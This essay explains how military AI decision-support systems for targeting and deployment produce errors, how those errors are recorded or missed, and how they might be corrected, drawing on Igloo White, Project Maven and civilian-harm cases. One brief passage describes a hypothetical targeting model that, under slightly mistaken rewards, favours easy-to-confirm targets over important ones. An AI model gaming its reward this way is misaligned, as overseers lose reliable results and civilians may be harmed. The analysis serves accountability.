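# Military AI for Targeting and Force Deployment: Learning from Errors in Combat

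## What targeting and deployment systems do, and how they change after combat

Armed forces use software to find and rank targets and to advise commanders on where to send troops, ships and aircraft. Much of it is decision-support software, which processes data and recommends an action to a person, who decides. Newer decision-support systems contain machine-learning models, which developers train on many examples labeled with the right answers. Developers improve these models by finding cases they got wrong and retraining them with the corrections.

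That method needs mistakes to learn from. A film-recommendation service makes millions that do little harm, but in combat the most instructive ones include a bombed house or a patrol sent into an ambush, and no army can decently wait to collect more of them. Many errors also go unnoticed, because the people who could report them may be dead or on the far side of a front line, and a strike on the wrong building can be recorded as a success. When an error is found, whether a force can correct the system depends a good deal on which part of it produced the error.

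### One site in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, which the press often calls the "kill chain", runs from finding a possible target, through review and attack, to assessing the result. In an invented example, an army stored shells ten years ago in a walled compound with a long shed at the edge of a town. The army left, and traders now use the shed as a vegetable market. Farmers drive there before dawn in old army-surplus trucks.

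Software is first used for detection. A drone films the compound, and a model labels each vehicle with a class and a score, in this case "military truck, 0.82". These labels are less reliable when the object sought is rare. Suppose the district has 1,000 trucks, 20 of them military, and the model flags 90 per cent of the military trucks and 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 18 military trucks and 49 civilian ones, so only about 27 per cent of its flags will be right.

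Data fusion combines reports from several sources into one picture, partly to weed out those 49. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial example, MetaConstellation, made by the software company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social-media posts, and according to Palantir it can alert operators under conditions they set. In the invented case, fusion joins the truck detections to the target database, the official record of sites and what the military believes each one is, which planners use to draw up strike lists. The compound's entry still reads "ammunition depot". Trucks at night beside a depot look like resupply, so the combined confidence rises, although the database entry is out of date and the truck detections are mistaken.

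A ranking program then places the compound fourteenth on a list of 200, because it gives depots a high weight. When an analyst asks for ways to attack the compound, the software matches available aircraft and munitions to it and estimates the harm to civilians nearby. That estimate also depends on the database. Few people sleep or trade in an ammunition depot, so the software predicts few casualties. One outdated entry has affected the identification, the rank and the harm estimate, and a reviewer might easily mistake these for separate reasons to approve the strike.

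The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives its own example, in which the target prepares to move. The analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft already overhead, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised harm estimate. The officers can weigh the greater risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that systems like this frame a decision before any person takes part in it. At the compound, the analyst would have to point out that the site is a market, because none of the options on the screen includes that information.

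After an attack, the military estimates what it hit and with what effect, a step called battle damage assessment. Software can compare images from before and after the attack and correctly detect that a shed has collapsed. But if the shed was targeted as an ammunition depot and nobody checks what it held, the record will list a destroyed ammunition depot even if it held no ammunition.

Force deployment, which means sending military units where they are needed, uses software at similar points. A planning system gathers each unit's position, fuel and ammunition, along with road conditions and reports of the enemy. It then forecasts what each unit will need and ranks the possible plans. Suppose it recommends sending a battalion to a northern bridge by the shortest road. A culvert on that road has washed out, but the engineer company that knows this has recorded it only in its own spreadsheet,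 so the battalion arrives six hours late.

Armed forces had software for planning such movements long before the present wave of AI. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined two possible uses of AI: resupplying ammunition to US Army artillery and other fires units, and planning daily air missions, a cycle in which deliberate planning takes 72 hours. It concluded that AI tools could speed up both and require fewer people, though these are proposals and not measured results. The main obstacle was access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and home-made spreadsheets. This also matters for correcting systems, because nobody can train or check a system against records it cannot read.

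### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In the invented case, by contrast, a person approved the strike on the market. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, made the same distinction in a March 2026 statement that CSET reproduces. He said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI tools could cut tasks that took hours or days to seconds.

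The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons has consequences for policy. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that generates target recommendations. They think this gap rests on the false assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because a human gives the order. Wood and colleagues treat decision support and autonomous weapons separately because they hold that criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another.

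Errors involving decision support are in one respect harder to investigate than those involving autonomous weapons. An inquiry into an autonomous weapon can concentrate on its sensors, its software and the order to activate it. In the case of the compound, investigators have to establish both why the software recommended the site and why the analyst agreed, and the remedy may be to change staffing or the layout of a screen. The difference between the two kinds of system can also be small in practice. For example, Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, can send a person's decision to fire directly to weapons.

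### Labels, training and frozen models

Wood and colleagues date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. With machine learning, developers do much of that work by collecting examples instead of writing rules. A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model an image, compares its output with the label (the recorded answer for that image), and calculates a penalty. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty and repeats the process over the whole collection.

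A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the score the model gave the labelled answer. Suppose the model has only two options for the farmer's truck, and scores "military" at 0.82 and "civilian" at 0.18. If the label is "civilian", the penalty is −ln 0.18, or 1.71, and training pushes the military score down. When that score falls to 0.40, the penalty is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. But someone may have labelled the truck "military" because the strike record placed it at a destroyed ammunition depot. The penalty is then only −ln 0.82, or 0.20, and training pushes the wrong score even higher, because the calculation treats the label as correct.

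Labels also limit the distinctions that a model can make. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, broadcast in March 2026, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson described an early case from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which Maven Smart System grew. Experienced analysts watching drone video could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the algorithms could not, sometimes because the object covered as few as three pixels. Microsoft, one of the contractors, reduced the classes to two, people and vehicles, although the military had wanted to distinguish men, women and children. A model with only one class for people could not make that distinction, however accurate it became. Manson stressed that the case does not represent today's algorithms.

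Developers normally freeze the model after training, so it does not change in use until they replace it. An analyst may therefore reject the same false detection forty times in a night and still see it again. Large language models, which train on text and can write briefings or answer questions, are usually frozen too, but their output depends heavily on the text that the surrounding software supplies with the question.

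### Four ways to change a system after an error

Suppose that a week after the strike, someone establishes that the compound was a market. The quickest remedy is to correct its entry in the target database, which takes minutes and keeps the site off the next strike list. But this doesn't correct lists that planners had already copied from the database, or the outdated entry for another former depot in the next town.

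Programmers can also change a rule. They might make the ranking program hold back any site whose entry nobody has reviewed for two years, until an analyst has looked at a recent picture. This covers every old entry at once, but if 3,000 entries are that old and each review takes 20 minutes, analysts will need 1,000 hours to review them all, and commanders in a hurry will ask for exceptions.

Retraining means producing a new version of the model from added or corrected data, here pictures of surplus trucks labeled "civilian". Its effects are wider and harder to foresee, because the model uses the same weights to score the farmers' trucks and every other vehicle. The new version may correctly classify the farmers' trucks as civilian but start to miss real army trucks. Engineers call this a regression, which is a new or returning fault caused by a change meant to improve the system. Someone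 therefore has to test the new version and decide whether to release it for operational use.

The fourth possibility is a form of continual learning, in which a system changes its own behaviour during use, without a new release. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, consulting databases and other tools, and some agents store notes for later use. After the analyst rejects the compound, an agent might save the line "trucks before dawn in this district are usually farmers" and retrieve it the following night. This would change the agent's recommendations without changing the model's weights. The note might prevent another mistake, but it would become dangerous if the enemy began moving shells in vegetable trucks. Testers would not see it unless someone had set up a way to inspect such notes.

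When people say that a fielded targeting system "learns", they usually mean the first three kinds of change, all of which people carry out. Manson told Democracy Now! that some algorithms failed to identify objects on the battlefield but later succeeded "with tweaks". CSET recommends that other commands have operators and engineers work together to develop software, as the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps does.

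There is little public evidence for the fourth. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic" ways of working, and it has since started Agent Network, a project on AI agents for battle management. The department is clearly paying for agents, but this does not establish that an agent in any fielded targeting system keeps notes from one strike to the next and changes its recommendations based on them. That may be happening in secret. Wood and colleagues point out that outsiders often have to guess how military systems are designed.

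### Igloo White

An earlier American system had no machine-learning model, and its operators changed it constantly. In September 1966 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered a system to obstruct the movement of men and supplies from North to South Vietnam. The Air Force operated part of it over the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos from December 1967, and that part became known as Igloo White. Aircraft dropped strings of seismic and acoustic sensors beside the roads. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* puts the number of sensors at more than 20,000. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand.

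*Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), a once-secret Air Force history, describes how analysts at the Infiltration Surveillance Center tracked convoys. Every five minutes, an IBM 360/65 computer printed each sensor's activations, minute by minute, for the previous 40 minutes. A number up to six showed the amount of activity, and a letter replaced it where a listener had identified the sound (T for a truck, V for voices). Analysts worked out a convoy's size, speed and direction from how activations moved along a string of sensors, helped by what they knew of the terrain and of individual sensors. The centre also used past data to predict the times and routes of future convoys, according to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins*.

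Caine's account describes many corrections, all made by people. During the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, American bombs and shells set off so many sensors that analysts could not log the signals, and they worked out a way to screen some out. That March, a new procedure limited their reports to significant groups of trucks, which left more time to judge each one. The trail seemed to fall quiet on several occasions, and the staff eventually traced the silence to American jamming aircraft supporting B-52 raids. Data losses in the relay fell from 40–60 per cent to about 17 per cent by early 1969.

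Finding out what the strikes achieved was harder. In one form of attack, fast jets tried to bomb a point on the road at the moment the computer predicted a truck would reach it. By mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the results of 64 per cent of these strikes, mainly because of the weather. On the night of 11 January, crews reported that 23 attacks had caused four fires and silenced one gun. Later photographs appeared to show 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing confirmed that these strikes had destroyed them.

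The totals were also disputed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 trucks in three successive dry seasons. Senate staff reported that most American officials reduced such figures by about 30 per cent, and that the latest total greatly exceeded the number of trucks the US embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reduced the figures by 75 per cent. Those reductions would leave 14,000 or 5,000 trucks for the last season. However, the magazine also cites an Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, so the lower figure is also uncertain.

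Caine thought the system was clearly improving. Between November 1968 and November 1969, the number of trucks damaged or destroyed per sortie rose from 0.4 to 0.6, and the estimated supplies getting through fell from 29 to 12 tons a day. A separate Air Force study found that the analysts' truck counts were close to what observers saw from the air. But the strike results came from the force's own reports, and the supply estimates drew on sensor data. Meanwhile, the North Vietnamese tried to fool the sensors by herding animals past them and leaving buckets of urine hanging from trees, and they kept building roads that had no sensors. In *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, Nalty (2005) concluded that the campaign had only inconvenienced the enemy. Both judgements can be right, because Igloo White could count trucks well on the roads it monitored and still fail to stop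 the supplies that mattered to the war.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a team to apply machine learning to military intelligence, starting with images and video. Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir took over and built the interface, Maven Smart System, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied models.

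The algorithms improved partly through use in combat. Manson names American support to Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion as one of the main points at which they began to improve. The United States passed on what it called "points of interest", avoiding the word "targets" because Washington did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. Her sources said that the American effort found Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could, and that in one case the Ukrainians hit a launcher 18 minutes after the warning. This is a reporter's account based on people close to the programme, and it includes no error rates. A hit on one launcher is little evidence of how often the software marked objects wrongly.

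By 2026 the system had more than 25,000 accounts and users in every American regional command. It helps them search data, select targets and pair those targets with weapons. Manson compares it to Google Earth with white dots, each labelled with a position, an identification and a judgement of friend or foe. CSET repeats a much-quoted comparison in which a 20-person team at XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. The comparison measures labour and speed, not how many of the targets were correct.

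The United States used the system on a far larger scale in the 2026 war with Iran. It announced 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and 11,000 after about a month. Manson cautioned that AI did not account for all of this. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed that one person had done in two weeks what took 50 to 100 people six months in the 2003 Iraq war, and for twice as many targets, but he was describing his own company's product. At the end of March the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played any part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab.

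Some changes to Maven have causes other than errors. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the system reportedly included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In March 2026, after a dispute with the company, the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using its products, and Palantir's technology chief later said that Maven was running on models from other makers. Replacing a model can change the system's behaviour as much as retraining does, and records of the old model's failures may be a poor guide to how the new one will fail.

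### Wiener's warning about war games

In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked where a machine that learns to fight would get its experience. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, started from a program that played checkers. The program periodically examined its past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

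Wiener thought it likely that similar machines would one day control the button in a "push-button war", and he argued that they could not learn from real wars. The wars needed to train one would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change so fast that the experience would be out of date by the time anyone had collected it. The machine would therefore have to train on war games, as commanders already did. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

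The first premise applies to nuclear war but not to conventional wars, which leave survivors and records. The Ukrainian episode suggests that developers have drawn on these. The second premise has held up better. Wiener observed that a chess player must also decide how much of the past is still relevant, since old games lose value as play develops. Pictures of an enemy's trucks from last year similarly lose value once the enemy changes how it hides them.

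His point about scoring applies beyond war games, wherever someone trains or judges a system by a number that stands in for the real aim. Records of real combat supply such numbers too, as the count of claimed trucks did. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a modern version, still hypothetical for fielded systems, in which overseers reward a targeting model in a slightly mistaken way and it comes to favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter more.

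Wiener partly anticipated the objection that his machine fires on its own, whereas a decision-support system lets a person refuse. He wrote that automation keeps designers and operators from understanding many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. A machine may also work so much faster than people that their criticism comes after the damage is done. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

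## Recording what a strike did

An army that has bombed a vegetable market has no record of what the strike did unless someone compiles one, whereas the owner of Wiener's bottle factory would eventually learn from his accounts that he was bankrupt. The information can come from the military's own damage assessment, a separate inquiry into harm to civilians, relatives, journalists, monitoring groups, or someone who walks through the ruins and asks who was there. The military's own assessment is the quickest of these sources, but also the most likely to repeat the mistake that led to the strike.

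### Battle damage assessment and the Kabul strike

Battle damage assessment can begin within minutes, with video from the aircraft or weapon and the crew's report. Under American doctrine, analysts first judge the physical damage, then whether the target can still do its job, and finally how its loss affects the larger system it belonged to, such as an air-defence network. The later steps need satellite pictures, intercepted messages or other intelligence, and may take days or weeks. Cloud or a shortage of aircraft can prevent these steps, as happened with most of the timed attacks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos.

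The record of a strike starts from what the target was believed to be, so a bombed market can be recorded as a destroyed depot. Overhead images also show a collapsed roof but not the people under it, and they rarely show whether a dead man was a soldier or a civilian.

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. American forces had followed the Toyota for about eight hours and believed it was carrying explosives for another attack. Central Command said the same day that large secondary explosions (blasts after the missile's own) indicated that there were explosives in the car. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous".

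The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Reporters from The New York Times interviewed his relatives and colleagues, examined the wreckage, and obtained security-camera footage that showed him loading containers of water at his office. They published their findings on 10 September. A week later the head of Central Command acknowledged that the strike had killed ten civilians, including up to seven children. Military investigators now thought a propane tank had most likely caused the second blast, which officials had presented as confirmation that the strike had hit the right target.

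The correction took 19 days, much less than in the other cases in this section. It helped that the strike took place in a capital city that reporters could reach and that was getting worldwide attention. Documents that The New York Times published in January 2023 show that military analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and within three hours had concluded that at least three children were dead. No public account attributes the choice of the car to software, but the case is still relevant to software because, for almost three weeks, anyone who took outcomes from the official account would have recorded this strike as a correct identification.

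### Claims of civilian harm

Armed forces that examine harm to civilians usually do so separately from battle damage assessment, and often only after someone claims that harm occurred. In the American process, staff check whether their own forces attacked at the reported place and time, review their information on the strike, and decide whether it more likely than not harmed civilians. The results depend heavily on what counts as evidence and on what happens to claims that don't meet that standard.

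US Africa Command confirmed that it carried out airstrikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on 14 and 15 November 2025. elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio*, a Spanish version of a Guardian investigation, reconstructs the attack of 15 November from photographs, video, X-rays of children's shrapnel wounds and witness testimony. It reports that the attack killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. But according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, which relays reporting by Al Jazeera, the command found too little evidence to tie the reported deaths to its strikes. The command did not say whether anyone had interviewed victims, hospital staff or other witnesses, and it said it could reopen the assessment if new information emerged.

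A claim that ends this way adds nothing to the official total, so anyone who later uses the total to judge how often strikes go wrong will treat deaths that could not be established as deaths that did not happen. UA.News notes that Africa Command has reversed some of its earlier denials in Somalia.

Investigators can sometimes reach witnesses even when the military rejects a claim of civilian deaths. After a strike in Somalia on 2 August 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed four "terrorists" and no civilians, and its internal assessment dismissed claims to the contrary. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the attack, including witnesses and people who had seen the bodies.

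Even when the military accepts a claim, it can take months to do so. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* follows the case of Abdul Rahman Khaled Al-Rawi, who was killed in an American strike. Months passed before the military conceded, in late 2024, that the strike had more likely than not killed two civilians. A further report the next July confirmed the death of one man and recorded that officials had sent condolences to his family. An American official had said that the forces were using computer vision, which recognises objects in images, to identify possible threats, but this does not establish that the software found this target. If a developer had waited for the official outcome, the model in use at the time of the strike would probably have been out of date by then.

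Claims of civilian casualties often come from outside groups. Airwars, a British organisation that records such casualties, has built a database of known American air and ground actions in Somalia since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), the database draws on statements by Africa Command, local and international news, photographs, video, social media posts, and military documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths at between 91 and 167, across 37 incidents that American forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the evidence fair. The same page gives the American figure as five deaths.

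Remote monitoring also has weaknesses. It depends on someone near the strike having a telephone and being willing to talk, which is hard to count on where an armed group controls the town. Local reports can disagree about whether a dead man was a fighter, which is one reason casualty totals are given as a range. The reports may also not identify who fired. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame on 16–18 November, but its figures combine deaths from air strikes and ground fighting and do not show which force killed whom.

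### The ground survey in Iraq

Visiting the site is slower and more dangerous, and investigators usually have to wait until the fighting has moved on. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did it systematically for *The Uncounted* (2017), published in The New York Times Magazine. Between April 2016 and June 2017 they went to the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, where an American-led coalition was fighting Islamic State. They talked to survivors, officials and informants, photographed bomb fragments, compared satellite pictures, and looked for anything nearby that Islamic State might have been using.

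In part of their investigation, Khan and Gopal tried to find every air strike in three places that Islamic State had held: the centre of Qaiyara, the town of Shura, and Aden, a district of east Mosul. They found 103 strikes and gave the coordinates and approximate dates to the coalition's analysts. About one strike in five had killed civilians. By the coalition's count at the time, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had done so, or one in 157. For about half of the strikes in their sample that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby.

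If both rates apply to the same 1,000 strikes, then 200 of them (20 per cent) killed civilians but the official record contains about six (0.6 per cent), so it misses about 97 per cent of the cases.

The official rate would also be a poor way to tell whether a correction had worked. If engineers halved the true number of harmful strikes, from 200 to 100, the expected number of recorded cases would fall from about six to about three. But even if nothing had improved, chance alone would produce three or fewer records about one time in eight. If the military also opened a telephone line for complaints and began to record 10 per cent of cases rather than 3 per cent, it would record about ten of the 100 harmful strikes, and the official rate would rise although the true rate had halved. Cutting the staff who take the complaints would lower the official rate even if the true rate had not fallen.

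The one-in-five figure comes from three towns, which are not a random sample of a campaign that also hit convoys, oil wells and positions in open country, where fewer civilians live. Even if the towns were typical, a sample of 103 strikes would leave a range of roughly 13 to 29 per cent, and the range would be wider still because strikes on the same town tend to resemble each other. Witnesses may have misremembered dates or hidden a neighbour's ties to Islamic State. The coalition's total was also provisional, because some claims were still under assessment.

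Even allowing for all this, a large gap remains. If only a quarter of the coalition's strikes hit places like these and the rest killed no civilians, the true rate would be 5 per cent, about eight times the official one.

*The Uncounted* also describes how an error can enter the record as a success. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the home of Basim Razzo in Mosul and killed four of his relatives. It then posted video of the strike online and described it as the destruction of an Islamic State car-bomb facility.

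### A detection in Barisha

A strike in Syria connects this problem to Project Maven. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, draws on Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe what happened 300 metres away. Most of the American surveillance was on the compound, but Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

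A man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, blew off his right arm and disabled part of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review and never released its results.

The detection itself may well have been correct. There was a vehicle that people had overlooked, so an engineer scoring the detector would probably count it as a success. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile. Outsiders can't tell from the published accounts whether Maven had marked it as a threat or simply as a vehicle, and the military has no reason to investigate as long as its official position is that the strike harmed no civilians.

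### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether software makes strikes more or less harmful overall. For Somalia, where Maven arrived at an American base in December 2017, according to Manson, Shabibi attempted to compare Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Airwars published the analysis with The Intercept in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the article and gives the main figures. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from those figures.

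| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and about 19 a higher toll per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is based on about nine harmful strikes before and a little over 30 after. A difference of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

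The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and his administration loosened that standard. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The Intercept (2025) attributes the increase in Somalia to the looser rules and notes that civilian casualty counts also rose in other American war zones. Those zones are hard to use as a comparison because Maven reached Iraq and Syria in the same month. Outside attention to Somalia may also have grown, which would increase the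 number of recorded deaths even if the actual number had not risen.

More strikes could themselves be an effect of Maven, which is designed to find more targets faster. To separate its influence from that of the rules, a researcher would need to compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept's version of the article acknowledges that this makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases.

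Shabibi claims that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support this only weakly, since they show no improvement but do not rule one out. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. It is unclear whether this applied in Somalia, because developers first trained the models on drone footage filmed there. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the published parts of the reply contain no figures.

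### Fewer people to keep the record

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, track and respond to civilian casualties more reliably. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), it called for more thorough planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. The plan also led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which began work in 2023 and was to help commands worldwide with training and assessments. A shared database of civilian harm was in development.

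The Pentagon cut much of this in 2025. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports, from an unreleased Pentagon document, that the centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by December and scrapped the database. Two defence officials told Turse that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents, including the strike on the school in Minab. At Central Command, the staff working on civilian harm fell from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. When Airwars tried to submit documentation to Southern Command, which directs strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, the command replied that it lacked the infrastructure to handle such reports.

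The Pentagon's inspector general reached similar conclusions in May 2026. Officials had proposed closing or shrinking large parts of the programme, and in May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Even without a formal decision, meetings stopped, staff left and some funding ended. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) quotes the inspector general's warning that the department might therefore fail to comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. On the day of the report, the commander of the war with Iran said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the defunded database could have helped corroborate them.

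Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation rather than an attempt to end the programme. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe him. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the defence secretary went against senior commanders' advice and that the Pentagon may restore part of the programme.

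The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Truthout reports that military personnel also use Maven Smart System and another AI tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment in areas of operations. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official who claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for people living there.

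Such tools could match hundreds of outside reports to strike logs by time and place, which is slow work for nine people. But they cannot interview a grandfather in Jamaame, and they depend on records that somebody has to collect. Using one system both to help choose targets and to describe the civilians around them is particularly risky, because an outdated entry like the one for the market could then cause errors in both the strike and the later assessment.

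The public has also received less information. DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command launched at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November, a record for the country.

### The Pentagon's count for 2025

The US military is one of very few that publish a yearly count of the civilians they have killed. The count for 2025, which became public in August 2026, was 153 killed and 243 injured, up from two killed and two injured in 2024. All of the 2025 casualties came from three strikes in Yemen in April, during a seven-week campaign against the Houthi movement. The strikes hit a house in Sanaa (five killed), the port of Ras Isa (80) and a detention centre (68).

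Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares this with Airwars' own records, which contain at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. Where both sides examined the same strike, their counts were close. Airwars counted at least 84 deaths at the port, and the Pentagon accepted one or two more deaths at the house in Sanaa than Airwars had first found. Military assessors can evidently count deaths well when they investigate. However, the Pentagon accepted only three incidents, a tenth of Airwars' number, and Airwars had referred all three to it. The official record seems to include about two thirds of the deaths, but the number of incidents matters more for learning from errors, because a small strike on the wrong house may reveal a fault that a large strike on a port does not.

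The difference may shrink, because as of February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 further incidents in Yemen, according to NDTV's *US Military Operations Killed 153 Civilians, Wounded 243 In 2025*. The count leaves out the people killed in attacks on boats, whom the administration calls "narco-terrorists"; Southern Command found no incident in its area in which civilian casualties were more likely than not. Outlook India's *Pentagon Review Confirms 153 Civilian Deaths From US Campaign Against Yemen Houthis* reports that the Pentagon has acknowledged that its estimates can differ from those of outside organisations and said that it bases them on its own investigations and available information.

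### What a usable record contains

Engineers cannot work out what to fix from a death toll alone. There may not even have been a malfunction, because a commander may have expected the deaths and approved the strike anyway. To distinguish an error from deaths the commander accepted, an investigator has to compare what the military believed before the strike with what it found afterwards. For the market strike, the military would need to keep the entry that read "ammunition depot" and its date, the detection scores for the trucks, the compound's place on the list, and the predicted number of casualties, as they stood when the analyst saw them. If someone later corrects the database by overwriting the old entry, investigators will see no reason for the strike.

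The record should also include which options the analyst saw and for how long, what he changed, and who approved the attack. It should give the outcome, the evidence for it, and the date each piece of evidence arrived. "Nobody has checked" and "no civilians harmed" should be separate entries. Otherwise every strike without a complaint counts as a success, and developers may later train a model on it. When the military revises a first finding, as it did after the Kabul strike, the record should keep the original so that investigators can see how long the military believed it and why. Strikes that apparently went well need the same details, because nobody can calculate an error rate without them.

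Finally, the record must identify the software version. Suppose that a force makes 1,500 strikes with one version of a targeting system and 500 with the next, and eventually confirms six strikes on the wrong target with each. If it has recorded the versions, it can see that the error rate rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent. Otherwise it sees only 12 errors in 2,000 strikes, a rate of 0.6 per cent, which gives no obvious reason for concern. The numbers of errors are small, but the increase would justify an urgent look at the update.

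A system like Maven needs more than one version number because its detection model, ranking rules and language model can all change on different days. So can the text or stored notes that the language model receives with a question. The force must also keep the original video and data, because an engineer cannot rerun the case without them, even with the old model.

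## Finding the cause of a wrong strike

With the original data and the old version of the software, investigators can rerun the strike on the vegetable market and change one thing at a time. If replacing "ammunition depot" with "market" in the target database removes the compound from the list of 200, the old entry was a cause of the strike. Next they restore the old entry and correct the detection model's labels on the farmers' trucks. If the compound only falls from fourteenth place to fortieth, the wrong labels raised its ranking, but planners might well have bombed the site anyway.

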